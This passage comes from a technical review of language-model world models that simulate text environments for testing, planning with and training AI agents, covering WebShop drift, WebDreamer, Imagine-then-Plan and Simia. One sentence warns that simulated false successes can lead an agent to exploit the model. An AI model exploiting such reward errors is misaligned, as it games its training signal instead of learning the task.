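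Trace2Env, the paper's proposed system, also uses a language model with no extra training, but gives it records to consult. For ALFWorld, a model turned 40 successful recorded episodes into a reference book of commands, state variables, recorded transitions and general rules. During a simulated episode, the simulator consults this book and separately tracks the current state. It correctly returned "nothing happens" for the "put" command, and the agent asked for help, found the right verb and recovered. The ScienceWorld gain, from 45% to 60%, is less certain because it amounts to six tasks in a test of 40.

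### Where the errors enter

WebShop has the lowest ratio of the four environments. GPT-4o produced all the training trajectories, so the simulator should be most accurate on GPT-4o's actions. GPT-4o's ratio was 0.99 in ALFWorld and 0.98 in TextWorld but 0.56 in WebShop, where five of the other six agents had higher ratios. Agent behaviour missing from the training data therefore can't be the main cause of the WebShop errors.

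Li and colleagues then started the WebShop episodes from the real store's search results and let the simulator predict the rest. GPT-4o's ratio rose from 56% to nearly 100%.

The likely reason is that an agent in WebShop opens a product by clicking its code, such as b07l6dv555, in the search results. A predictor can write a convincing results page, but it can't predict which products a search will return. If it invents a code and the agent clicks on it, that click fails when the actions are replayed in the real store. Once the history contains a real results page, the predictor has real codes to use, and much of what follows is the site's fixed page layout. The hidden list in the ALFWorld prompt likewise supplies details the predictor would otherwise have to invent.

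This result covers one agent in one environment, and GPT-4o fails about 70% of WebShop tasks even in the real store, so many of the simulated episodes could contain errors that the ratio doesn't reflect. Still, the result indicates that most of the damage occurs when the environment reveals something new.

Some simulator errors are unrelated to missing facts. Li and colleagues estimate that in about 10% of WebShop cases the simulator cuts off the list of permitted clicks after the opening bracket, which leaves the agent with no valid action. In about 5%, a long episode degenerates into repetitions of the same "Instruction:" block. In ALFWorld, they estimate an error rate of about 0.5%, and the typical error is a misplaced object, such as a mug in the sink that should be on the countertop.

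### Drift, and training a model to repair it

Errors that grow as a simulator reads back its own output are usually called drift. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning*, measured how prediction quality changes with how far ahead the model predicts. To vary only that distance, they predicted the same target observation from one to ten steps before it, giving the model the actions in between. They compared a model that predicts one step at a time, using each prediction as input for the next, with a model that takes the whole list of actions at once and writes only the changes each action causes. Ordinary code then applies those changes, so a fact that no action changes can't get lost in rewriting.

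They also planted a false fact in the starting state. The step-by-step model kept carrying it forward, while the false fact's influence faded in the model that wrote a list of changes. At ten steps, their method did 12.3% better on ScienceWorld than the best competitor that predicted directly from the raw history. On Jericho, a collection of text adventure games, its error was nearly 30% lower.

This method needs the full list of actions in advance, which suits an agent comparing complete plans. But a simulator has to respond to one action at a time, because the agent chooses its next action after reading the last response. The simulator's input therefore has to include its own earlier outputs, so the alternative is to train it to handle the mistakes in them.

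*WorldTUI* (Edwardsson, 2026) describes a language model of 360 million parameters that imitates a terminal without running a shell or file system. The model receives each keypress and predicts which rows of the screen change and where the cursor goes. Edwardsson recorded 336,000 sessions of real programs running in containers and fine-tuned the model on them. It learned ordinary typing quickly, but a single wrong letter in a filename could persist for the rest of a long session.

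His remedy borrows from DAgger, an older method that trains a model on situations its own actions lead to as well as on good demonstrations. He picks a point in a recorded session, lets the model predict the next one to four events on its own, and compares the resulting screen with the recorded one. If the difference is small, he builds a training example in which the model starts from its own faulty screen, reads the next keypress, and has to produce the changes that lead to the correct screen.

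Edwardsson allows a correction only if the model could have inferred it. Any word that a correction introduces must have appeared on an earlier real screen or in the user's typing. Suppose the user created notes.txt and the model's screen now shows note.txt. The right name is in the history, so the model can learn to restore it. If the model instead lists a file that nobody has mentioned, the recorded screen shows the true name, but the model cannot infer it. Edwardsson argues that training on such cases would reward hallucination.

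About a third of the sampled sessions produced usable corrections, and Edwardsson repeated the process three times with the latest model. This and some extra training data raised the model's score on his PresetBench test from 24 to 38 out of 47, and the extra data may account for part of the gain. A repair can also come too late for an agent, which may already have copied the wrong filename into its next command. Because Edwardsson skips cases where the two screens differ a lot, the training covers the beginning of drift but not the collapse that can follow.

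### Agents unlike the one in the log

An episode can also go wrong because the agent does something the recorded agent seldom did. According to the theory above, a model's average error on a log puts no useful limit on its error for such actions. With the Qwen simulator, GPT-4o-mini's ratio was 0.70 in ScienceWorld and 0.71 in TextWorld, compared with 0.90 and 0.98 for GPT-4o. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to weaker agents taking actions that don't serve the task, which lead to situations the GPT-4o records don't cover. But skill doesn't fully explain the ratios. Gemini 2.5 Flash wins every TextWorld game when it plays directly, yet its ratio there was only 0.76.

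To test whether more varied trajectories help, they trained two ScienceWorld simulators on 4,000 trajectories each. One used only GPT-4o's trajectories, and the other used 1,000 from each of the first four agents in the table.

| Agent | Direct success | Replayed, GPT-4o data | Replayed, mixed data | Ratio, GPT-4o data | Ratio, mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 24.0% | 18.0% | 18.0% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
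| GPT-4o | 35.0% | 26.7% | 26.7% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5 | 68.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.0% | 57.4% | 49.7% | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| *Average, agents in the mix* | 48.3% | 40.4% | 38.6% | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.6% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 36.8% | 39.0% | 42.6% | 1.06 | 1.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.4% | 36.4% | 36.4% | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.0% | 51.8% | 45.6% | 0.92 | 0.82 |
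| *Average, agents not in the mix* | 37.2% | 33.3% | 33.7% | 0.83 | 0.91 |

Li and colleagues conclude that diverse behaviour in the training data is crucial. The average ratio for the four agents outside the mix rose from 0.83 to 0.91, but this is a mean of the individual ratios, and most of the rise comes from GPT-4o-mini, the agent with the lowest success rate. Its ratio rose from 0.49 to 0.81, which corresponds to eight more successes in 195 episodes. Across all four agents, replayed successes rose from 260 to 263 out of 780, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had twelve fewer.

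The Claude row is harder to explain. Claude's replayed success fell by about eight points with the mixed training set, even though that set contained 1,000 of its trajectories and the other had none. GPT-4o's success did not fall when the number of its trajectories dropped from 4,000 to 1,000. If coverage of an agent's behaviour were the main influence, Claude's success should have risen and GPT-4o's should have fallen. The differences are small and each condition was run only once, so the experiment doesn't show how much mixing helps.

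For the four unseen agents, the GPT-4o-only simulator underestimated success, reporting it in 25.9% of episodes when 33.3% of the action lists actually worked. The mixed simulator overestimated it, reporting 43.5% when 33.7% worked. For training an agent, false successes are probably worse than false failures because they can lead to model exploitation.

New rooms caused much less trouble than new agents. ALFWorld has one set of test games that rearranges familiar types of room and another with room types or layouts absent from training. The Qwen simulator's ratio was 0.94 on the rearranged rooms and 0.96 on the new ones, and the Llama simulator's was 0.97 and 0.94, all close to the ratios on the standard test games. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the simulator learned how the game works and did not memorise layouts, which seems right. But the prompt describes each new room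 in full and the rules stay the same, so these tests don't show how the simulator would handle an appliance whose behaviour appears in no training record.

### Choosing what to record

A simulator may lack a rule, such as which verb ALFWorld accepts, or a fact, such as what a shop has in stock. Developers can fill these gaps in several ways, but with a fixed budget, adding more records of one kind means including fewer of another.

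| Source of records | What it adds | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Expert logs | How tasks go when the agent chooses well | Few refusals and dead ends, so the simulator has to guess at them |
| Failed episodes | How the environment answers bad actions | Little, if the agent produced them anyway |
| Several agents | Other ways of going about a task | Fewer records of each agent |
| Deliberate exploration | Actions that no task calls for | Fewer records of paths to success |
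| Real responses fetched during the episode | Facts that no log can supply | A working connection to the environment |

*Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) keeps failed episodes in its training data, as Li and colleagues did. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) ran a related test with robots. It trained two predictors, each on the same 200 expert demonstrations plus 1,000 unfiltered episodes, including failures. One predictor's extra episodes came from the fully trained policy, and the other's came from an earlier version of that policy, whose behavior was more varied. The second predictor did better on held-out data. Partly trained versions of a policy, which developers normally discard, may therefore be a good source of training data for a world model.

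Developers have already begun collecting training data from several agents. Deshpande (2026), in *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models*, had twelve different models generate the 239,403 training trajectories and cites Li and colleagues' result as the reason.

In *How To Train Your World Model*, Ashok, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) varied how often the recording agent explored instead of pursuing its task, from never to always in steps of 25 percentage points. They measured the reward an agent earned when it planned with a predictor built from the recordings. Never exploring and always exploring gave the lowest rewards in all four environments they tested. Fine-tuned predictors did best when 75% of actions were exploratory. Predictors that instead retrieved similar recorded transitions into their prompts did best at 50%, perhaps because retrieval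 is more likely to return irrelevant transitions when more of the recorded actions are exploratory.

Three quarters is a high share, and it comes from small collections of at most 2,560 transitions. A log with 40,000 trajectories naturally contains many mistakes, so the best share there could be lower. The size of the collection also affected which method worked. Lookup came close to its best result with 40 transitions in two of the environments, while fine-tuning achieved almost nothing until it had about 80 and then kept improving.

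*A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) reports that random walks often loop back to states they have already visited and seldom get far from the start, so the paper also trains models on random walks altered to reach more of the state space. However, in earlier work on board games, models learned the state of the board better from random legal moves than from optimal ones, apparently because optimal games teach a model which moves are good but leave out other legal moves.

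Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, found that an agent can explore less as it trains. They used reinforcement learning to train small language models in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 16.3% of puzzles on a single attempt and 47.3% at least once in eight attempts. After training, it solved 25.6% on a single attempt but only 34.0% in eight, because it had become better at one kind of solution and stopped finding others. The same thing happened in FrozenLake, where the agent crosses a grid of ice with holes in it. Both success rates rose in ALFWorld and WebShop, where the descriptions read like ordinary English. An agent that explores less is a poor choice for collecting world-model training data, because its attempts become more and more alike.

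Chen and colleagues had better results when the model first played freely and learned to predict what its own actions did, before any training on reward. Its single-attempt success rate in Sokoban then reached 59.8%, compared with 20.2% when they generated the practice games with random moves. The lower score does not necessarily contradict Ashok and colleagues' finding that exploration helps, because they trained a predictor separate from the agent. Chen and colleagues trained the agent itself, and their fine-tuning also taught it to reproduce the recorded moves, so random games taught it to move at random. The random games also attached the same stock sentence of reasoning to every move.

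Agents that trained on their own experience visited 25 distinct Sokoban states, compared with 40 for agents with reward training alone. But by the paper's figures, about 12 of the 25 were on a path that led to success, compared with 5 of the 40. Chen and colleagues call this more useful exploration, though the measure is partly circular, since an agent that wins more often will have more of its states on winning paths.

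A developer can also use the model's errors to choose what data to record next. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) found that models that predict images invent content mainly where training data is sparse, and that signals available while the model runs can reveal those areas. Its system used those signals to guide data collection and adapted to an unseen environment with only 50 real trajectories. Text simulators could use the same approach with a reliable signal, but so far one is harder to get for text.

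A simulator can't learn from logs what a shop's search returns today. The WebShop result suggests fetching the search results page from the real site and simulating the rest, and some training systems retrieve real web pages in a similar way. The real system then has to be running, which removes part of the reason for having a simulator. But much of what a simulator can't guess comes from actions that only read, such as a search or a file listing, and these are usually easy and safe to run on the real system. Irreversible actions, such as a purchase or a cancellation, often return a short, predictable reply.

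Stored records can partly replace the live connection, provided the simulator doesn't confuse one episode's facts with another's. A recorded terminal session shows how a file listing looks, but the files in it belong to a different machine. Trace2Env therefore labels each record it retrieves as supporting, uncertain or useful only for format. In its single-step terminal tests, adding recorded transitions to a bare list of commands and state variables raised the score by about 2.5 points out of 100. Adding only the general rules a model had drawn from those records did not raise it.

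## Experiments on planning with predicted next states

Predicting next states for planning is usually easier than simulating a whole episode, which requires staying accurate throughout. In planning, the agent returns to the real environment after each action, so the next prediction starts from a real history.

### The planning loop

At each step, the policy proposes several candidate actions. The world model predicts the outcome of each, and a scoring model, often another language model, rates how much each outcome would help with the task. The agent takes the highest-rated action, reads the real observation and starts again from there. Control engineers call this model predictive control.

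*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced WebDreamer, a planner of this kind for web agents. In one example, the agent can click "Office Products", click "Electronics" or type "Disk" into a search box. GPT-4o describes how the page would change after each action, then rates each imagined outcome as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). The planner averages the ratings over several simulations. Clicking "Electronics" gets the highest average, 0.8, so the agent clicks it.

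The number of predictions grows quickly with search depth. With $b$ candidates at each step and a depth of $d$ steps, a full search requires $b + b^2 + \dots + b^d$ predictions for each real action. With three candidates, this comes to 3 predictions at depth 1 and 39 at depth 3. A ten-step task searched to depth 3 would therefore take 390 predictions, plus the calls that propose and rate the actions.

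Prediction errors also accumulate along each imagined path, and a larger search gives the scoring model more chances to pick a bad action by mistake. If every option is bad and each has an independent 5% chance of looking good because of a wrong prediction, the chance that at least one looks good is 14% with 3 options and 75% with the 27 outcomes of a full depth-3 search.

*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) includes a small test in which searching two steps ahead with a language model's predictions scored 0.0 and took 86 seconds per episode. Some of the predictions may have failed only because the code running the test couldn't parse them, in which case it assumed that nothing had changed. Random actions averaged 3.8, and an agent following a simple rule, with no model, scored 5.0. Searching three steps ahead scored 7.5, whether the planner used the true rules or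 a program that a model had written to imitate them.

### Two web agents

An agent can also search by clicking through the real site and backing up when a path fails, but it can't undo an order it has placed. The search agent that Gu and colleagues used for comparison runs only on test sites that researchers host themselves, where it can return to an earlier page by resetting the site and repeating its clicks.

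WebDreamer first used GPT-4o to predict next states, without training it on web transitions. Gu and colleagues then trained a cheaper predictor, the 7-billion-parameter Dreamer-7B. Software clicked, hovered and typed at random on pages from 1.2 million web addresses, taking a screenshot before and after each action. Qwen2-VL-72B, a model that reads images and text, described what had changed, and Dreamer-7B learned to produce those descriptions. The 3.1 million page changes were real, but the training descriptions covered only the parts that Qwen2-VL-72B mentioned.

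The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when the planner looks one step ahead. VisualWebArena uses self-hosted copies of websites, and the other two benchmarks use live ones.

| Predictor | VisualWebArena (233 tasks) | Online-Mind2Web (100 tasks) | Mind2Web-Live (104 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (agent acts directly) | 17.6 | 26.0 | 20.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, untrained | 17.2 | 31.0 | 19.2 |
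| Qwen2-VL-72B, untrained | 21.0 | 31.0 | 18.3 |
| Dreamer-7B | 21.9 | 35.0 | 24.0 |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 23.6 | 37.0 | 25.0 |
| Search in the real site | 26.2 | | |

Dreamer-7B is Qwen2-VL-7B after training on page changes, so comparing their rows shows the effect of that training. Across all 437 tasks, the agent completed 88 without a planner, 91 with Qwen2-VL-7B as the predictor, 111 with Dreamer-7B and 118 with GPT-4o. Planning with Qwen2-VL-7B barely helped, while planning with Dreamer-7B gave most of the improvement seen with GPT-4o. The 20-task gain from training is about 1.6 standard errors if each result counts as an independent sample, so it is suggestive but not conclusive.

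Gu and colleagues then trained the predictor further on 25,000 interactions from each of the three VisualWebArena sites. This raised the total there from 51 completed tasks to 54. They describe the result as surpassing GPT-4o, but their table has the two tied at 23.2%. (The GPT-4o figure is one task lower than in their main results.)

They also tested whether the planner needed predictions. On the shopping tasks, they had the scoring model rate the candidate actions without any predicted outcomes. This did slightly better than the agent with no planner but much worse than full WebDreamer.

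With GPT-4o as the predictor on Online-Mind2Web, planning one, two or three steps ahead always beat acting directly, but one step worked best. The longer simulations kept including actions that suited the task but weren't available on the imagined page. Every path then looked promising, so the scoring model had little basis for choosing between them. Gu and colleagues did not report the same test with the trained predictor.

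In *Web Agents with World Models*, which appeared a month before WebDreamer, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained the predictor on recorded transitions from the start. They first tested existing models. Given a page and an action, four models had to choose which of two similar pages came next, and they were right 55% of the time on average, against 50% for guessing. In another test, GPT-4o had to pick the right action from ten. It was right 53% of the time when it saw only the current page and 73% when it also saw the page each action would lead to. That 20-point gain is a rough estimate of how much near-perfect one-step predictions help with a single decision.

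For training data, GPT-4o-mini attempted 870 invented tasks on WebArena, a set of realistic test websites, and produced about 14,000 transitions. A full page averages about 4,000 tokens, and most of it stays the same after a click. So Chae and colleagues used a program to match the elements of the pages before and after each action and list what it had added, deleted or updated. A language model then turned the list into a short description, which Llama 3.1 8B learned to predict.

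They compared four versions on 200 tasks, with the same model choosing the candidate actions:

| What the scoring model sees | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| The action only, with no prediction | 18.0% |
| Predictions from GPT-4o-mini, given two examples | 17.5% |
| Predictions of the whole next page, from the trained model | 14.5% |
| Predictions of what changes, from the trained model | 22.0% |

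Training helped, but the agent completed only nine more tasks than with the prompted model, and the two predictors are different models. The form of the prediction made a bigger difference. When the same Llama model was trained to write the whole page, the agent completed 15 fewer tasks and did worse than with no prediction. Bai and colleagues' fine-tuned predictor, which also wrote full observations, had the same effect. Both results fit the objective mismatch described earlier.

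On the full benchmark of 812 tasks, Chae and colleagues' planner raised GPT-4o's success rate from 12.8% to 16.6%. An agent that searched the real sites reached 19.2%, which is 2.6 points higher. Real search also led WebDreamer by 2.6 points. But the search agent started from a higher baseline, 15.0% without search, so its gain of 4.2 points was only slightly larger than the planner's 3.8. The planner took 140 seconds per task and the search agent took 748, because the search agent has to repeat its earlier clicks every time it goes back to an earlier page.

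With GPT-4o-mini choosing the actions, the planner nearly doubled success on map tasks, from 11.6% to 22.3%, but barely changed it on shopping tasks, from 18.8% to 19.3%. Chae and colleagues suggest this is because a shop's search results vary so much. Of 50 wrong predictions they examined, 42% described things that would not be on the page, such as products the store didn't sell.

They also tried planning several steps ahead. They used the predictor only to compare actions at each level and moved deeper on the real site, because prediction errors would have accumulated over several simulated steps. With three candidate actions, going from depth 1 to depth 3 raised the success rate from 17.1% to 19.6%. Comparing nine candidates at depth 1 did slightly better, at 20.5%.

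### Checking before buying

In *From Word to World*, Li and colleagues used their trained predictor in WebShop only to check purchases, which end the episode and can't be reversed. When the agent is about to check out, the predictor simulates the purchase. If it predicts success, the agent buys. Otherwise the agent keeps shopping, and the number of checks is limited.

| Agent | No checks | Up to 2 | Up to 4 | Up to 10 | Up to 50 |
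|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.99% | 7.50% | 7.55% | 7.59% | 7.59% |
| GPT-4o | 29.36% | 32.41% | 33.94% | 34.86% | 36.70% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 17.73% | 33.33% | 27.05% | 29.37% | 25.60% |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.14% | 23.59% | 23.59% | 23.08% | 25.13% |
| GPT-5 | 51.00% | 53.27% | 53.77% | 53.27% | 51.50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.00% | 31.00% | 29.50% | 28.00% | 27.50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.00% | 62.00% | 65.00% | 64.00% | 62.00% |

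Every agent did better with checks than without, but more checks didn't always help. Li and colleagues explain that repeated checks change the history the agent reads, which changes its behaviour and leads it into situations where the predictions are less reliable. They recommend allowing 2 to 10 checks.

That explanation is plausible, but the table is weak evidence for it. It includes no uncertainty estimates. GPT-4o's percentages are consistent with about 109 episodes per setting, so its rise from 29.36% to 36.70% would mean 40 successes instead of 32. GPT-4-turbo's results fall, rise and fall again as the limit increases beyond two checks, which looks more like noise than steady harm from extra checking. Without GPT-4-turbo, the average gain is 2.7 points with up to 2 checks and 2.8 points with up to 50.

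The experiment varied only how often the agent could check and always used the trained predictor, so it can't show whether grounding mattered. The check also depends mostly on the predictor's success signal and hardly at all on a predicted page. A useful control would be a prompted model that judges whether the chosen product fits the instruction.

### Choosing how far to look ahead

In *Imagine-then-Plan*, the agent decides at each step how many future steps to imagine, from 0 to 5 in ALFWorld and from 0 to 8 in ScienceWorld. For each imagined step, the policy writes an action and the predictor writes the resulting observation. The policy then reads the imagined steps before choosing its real action. One version keeps the policy frozen and uses only prompting. The other trains the policy and adds a small output layer that picks the number of steps to imagine.

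Recorded demonstrations don't include the right depth, so the method creates a label for it. It tries each depth $k$ and chooses the one that makes the expert's recorded action $a^*_t$ most probable, after a charge for each imagined step:

$$\tilde K_t = \arg\max_k \big[\log p(a^*_t \mid s_t, \hat\tau^{(k)}_t) - \lambda k\big]$$

Here $s_t$ is the current observation with its context, $\hat\tau^{(k)}_t$ is the imagined stretch of $k$ steps, and $\lambda$ is the penalty per imagined step. Suppose the log-probability of the expert's action is −1.0 with no lookahead, −0.9 with one step and −0.3 with three, and $\lambda$ is 0.2. The scores are then −1.0, −1.1 and −0.9. Three steps scores highest, so it is the label. The imagined stretches follow the expert's actions, so they can reveal the action that the policy is supposed to work out. The labels may therefore exaggerate the value of looking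 ahead.

After this supervised stage, the policy trains by reinforcement learning in the real environment, with the same kind of charge for lookahead in its reward. On 140 ALFWorld test games, with Qwen3-8B as the policy, the results were:

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Prompting only, lookahead with trained predictor | 41.4% |
| Prompting only, similar compute spent comparing candidate actions without predictions | 36.4% |
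| Fine-tuned on expert demonstrations, no lookahead | 70.7% |
| Fine-tuned with lookahead, no reinforcement learning | 71.4% |
| Fine-tuned with lookahead, then reinforcement learning | 88.6% |

Adding lookahead to fine-tuning gained one game out of 140. The other 24 games gained came with reinforcement learning, which gave the agent more real experience as well as practice in using predictions. The ablation removes this training but keeps the lookahead, so it doesn't show how much of the gain depends on predictions. Testing the trained agent with lookahead switched off would show that. The effect of lookahead is easier to isolate in the prompting comparison, where neither version trains the policy and lookahead gained seven games.

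The experiments also varied how far ahead the agent looked (the depth) and which model made the predictions. As depth increased, the share of correct facts in the predictions fell steadily, but the agent's success rate rose until depth 3 and then declined. Letting the agent choose its own depth worked better than any fixed depth and used fewer tokens. With a frozen policy, DeepSeek-V3.2 without ALFWorld training was a noticeably worse predictor than much smaller models trained on ALFWorld transitions. After reinforcement learning the gap was much smaller, perhaps because the policy had learned when to ignore bad predictions. Even with an adaptive depth, the typical decision took 14 seconds, more than half of which was spent on predictions.

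### Looking things up before predicting

Many prediction errors in these studies concern facts the predictor had no way of knowing. Li, Inan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica*, let the predictor look them up. For each proposed action, it can send up to six read-only queries to the real system, such as opening a file or finding a customer's record, and run Python on the results. If the agent proposes replacing a word in a document, the predictor reads the document and runs a short program that makes the replacement in a copy, leaving the original unchanged.

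Their planner also differs from WebDreamer's by using best-of-$N$. The agent plays out $N$ complete attempts using predicted observations, the simulator scores them, and only the highest-scoring one runs in the real system. Because the agent sees no real observations until the end, an early error can spoil the whole attempt.

They tested it on $\tau$-bench (the predecessor of $\tau^2$-Bench), AppWorld and OfficeBench. In AppWorld, agents write code to operate nine simulated apps. OfficeBench covers documents, spreadsheets and email. The table shows results for one agent, Qwen3.5-35B, pooled across the subsets of each benchmark.

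| Where observations come from | $\tau$-bench, N=1 | N=16 | AppWorld, N=1 | N=16 | OfficeBench, N=1 | N=16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model, no queries | 15.9% | 25.6% | 6.3% | 14.0% | 7.3% | 17.0% |
| Qwen-AgentWorld, no queries | 42.1% | 62.8% | 13.0% | 28.5% | 37.7% | 54.0% |
| Prompted model with queries | 64.0% | 78.7% | 24.6% | 45.3% | 46.7% | 61.7% |
| The real environment | 67.7% | 81.1% | 33.2% | 81.4% | 52.3% | 69.3% |

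With $N=1$ the agent has no alternatives to choose from, so these columns show how much prediction errors lower performance. On $\tau$-bench, the agent completed 67.7% of tasks when it acted directly in the real environment, but only 15.9% when it prepared its actions inside the prompted simulator. Qwen-AgentWorld started from the same base model as that simulator and was trained largely on real trajectories, so the difference between the first two rows is the strongest evidence in this group of studies that grounding a predictor in real trajectories helps planning. However, the two predictors may have had different prompts, so training may not explain the whole difference.

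Planning with simulated attempts did not always beat acting directly. The best of 16 attempts simulated with Qwen-AgentWorld succeeded less often than one attempt in the real environment on $\tau$-bench and AppWorld, and only slightly more often on OfficeBench. The predictor with queries beat a single real attempt on all three benchmarks, by 9 to 12 points. But with GPT-5.4 as the agent on AppWorld, the best of 16 simulated attempts reached 65.3%, while acting directly reached 72.0%. Combining four independent predictions for each step raised the 65.3% to 77.8%.

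Li, Inan and colleagues also measured one-step accuracy with Qwen3.5-35B. The predictor was right 82.2% of the time on OfficeBench and 41.1% on AppWorld with queries, compared with about 6% and 7% without them. The single simulated attempt with queries came closer to the real success rate on OfficeBench, where the predictions were more accurate, as one would expect if accuracy matters for planning.

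They argue that the predictor should choose each query after seeing the answer to the previous one. For example, a customer's record names an account, the account names a policy, and the policy contains the exception that decides the outcome. In their theorem, the relevant fact lies at the end of $D$ lookups, each of which could point to any of $K$ places. A predictor that chooses each read based on earlier results needs at most $D+1$ reads, while one that has to choose all its reads in advance needs about $(1-\delta)K^D$ to keep its error rate at or below $\delta$. With three lookups, ten possibilities each and a 10% error rate, the first needs at most 4 reads and the second about 900. This is a worst case, and real systems usually provide better clues about where to look.

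An ablation tested this by making the predictor choose its six queries in advance. On AppWorld with GPT-5.4, success fell by 5 points on the easiest tasks and 16 on the hardest. The direction of the effect fits the theorem, but GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-35B lost exactly the same number of tasks in seven of the eight subsets, including 7, 21 and 41 tasks on AppWorld's three difficulty levels. Independent runs of two different models would be very unlikely to match that closely, so the size of the effect needs replication.

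The method also needs a live system that allows safe reads, and reading a record doesn't always reveal how the system will respond to a change. For example, a cancellation might fail because of a rule that no query exposes.

### Long tasks and the missing comparisons

Most of these tasks are short. WebDreamer's agent took four or five actions per task on average, and Chae and colleagues limited theirs to five. According to *Imagine-then-Plan*, ALFWorld tasks average 8 steps and ScienceWorld tasks 15. One step of lookahead covers a good part of a five-step task but very little of a hundred-step one. On a longer task, the planner depends more on the scoring model to give high scores to pages that lead towards a goal many steps away, and better predictions can't make up for a scoring model that fails to do this.

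Researchers can separate the two problems by giving the same planner perfect predictions. Ashok and colleagues do this by keeping the policy fixed, changing only the predictor, and dividing the planner's reward by its reward with a perfect world model. If the planner still fails most tasks with perfect predictions, the problem is in the candidate actions or the scoring. Neither web study ran this control on whole tasks.

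More accurate predictions don't always lead to better plans, even in simpler settings. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) studied models that predict compressed internal representations, without language. In one environment, a 93% cut in prediction error improved planning less than a 0.3% cut did in another. Only one of six effects was clearly positive, but the tests used three training seeds and 50 planning trajectories, so they could have missed modest effects.

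An agent may also fail to use good predictions. The planners above follow a fixed procedure, but developers can instead offer the world model as a tool and let the agent decide when to consult it. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) found that agents given this choice hesitated, over-analysed and misread the simulated results.

Most of the gains here amount to only a few more tasks solved, so statistical uncertainty is another problem. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026) reports that an agent with no world model succeeded 44.4% of the time in one planning test, with an interval from 34% to 56%. Most of the improvements in the web studies would be too small to detect with an interval that wide.

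The largest gap in these studies is that they compare trained predictors with untrained ones, so they can't separate the value of real observations from the value of training. A predictor might also improve by learning to write short, relevant descriptions, which it could learn from model-generated transitions. The missing experiment would train one copy of a base model on recorded transitions and another on an equal number of model-generated transitions in the same format, then test both with the same planner on the same long tasks.

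## Experiments that train agents inside a simulated environment

The experiments below train agents on episodes simulated by a world model, then test them in the benchmark's own environment. Developers can discard the world model after training, whereas an agent that plans with one needs it every time it acts. Errors in the simulated episodes matter only if the agent learned something false from them.

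Researchers train agents inside a simulated environment in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, a capable agent attempts tasks in the simulator, and a second agent learns to reproduce its actions. In reinforcement learning, the agent being trained acts in the simulator, which must also supply the reward.

### Simulation from a prompt

The simplest simulator is a general-purpose language model with a description of the environment in its prompt. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) used such models, under the name Simia, for both kinds of training.

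To create supervised training data, GPT-5 or o4-mini reads the tool descriptions, the rules, the required format and one existing trajectory, then writes a complete new trajectory, including the customer's requests, the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and the observations. In one example, the agent requests a customer's details with a call that doesn't appear in the sample trajectory, so the model reuses details from the conversation and makes up an email address and a date of birth. Ordinary code then repairs broken formatting and discards trajectories that call unknown tools, but it doesn't check whether the observations are true.

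Simia uses some recorded data, since its sample trajectories come from existing datasets. It expanded about 5,000 airline and retail trajectories into 90,000, and 76 office tasks into 30,000, or nearly 400 per sample.

On the airline and retail parts of $\tau^2$-Bench, Qwen3-8B scored 23.8% before training, 35.7% after fine-tuning on the 5,000 original trajectories and 49.3% after fine-tuning on the simulated ones. Much of the gap between the last two scores could come from having 18 times as much data. With equal amounts of data, simulated trajectories did better on $\tau^2$-Bench and about as well on two other benchmark suites. The $\tau^2$-Bench advantage may come partly from better actions, because GPT-5 and o4-mini also wrote the agent's side of the simulated trajectories. More data didn't help on WebShop, where Qwen3-8B scored 68.6% with the original trajectories and 67.3% with the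 expanded set.

For reinforcement learning, o4-mini writes one observation at a time, using the history, the tool descriptions and a sample trajectory. At the end it judges whether the agent completed the task and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Li, Inan and colleagues compared this with training in the real environment on OfficeBench:

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Tasks with two apps | Tasks with three apps |
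|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| Then reinforcement learning in the real environment | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| Then reinforcement learning in the simulator | 64.7% | 34.5% |

The benchmark's percentages fit test sets of 51 and 55 tasks, so agents trained in the simulator solved about five more of the 106 tasks than agents trained in the real environment. Li, Inan and colleagues attribute the difference to the simulator's more informative feedback. In one case, the real environment returned only a fixed failure message, while the simulator explained that the proposed meeting overlapped with a lunch break. The simulated message was less faithful but easier to learn from. An agent trained this way might come to expect explanations that the real system never gives, although the test scores show no sign of this.

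### What "no real data" means in DreamGym

*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamGym, a system in which agents learn without collecting any real transitions themselves. But the simulator they learn in is Llama 3.1 8B, which Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on logs of real episodes from public benchmark data. A language model first wrote an explanation of why each recorded action led to the next state, and the simulator learned to write the explanation followed by the state.

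During training, the simulator receives the task, the history and a few similar transitions from a store of past experience. The store starts with real records and then adds the simulator's own output. The simulator also determines whether the task has succeeded and, if so, gives a reward of 1 at the final step. It produces simplified pages, such as a shop page that lists the items without the underlying code.

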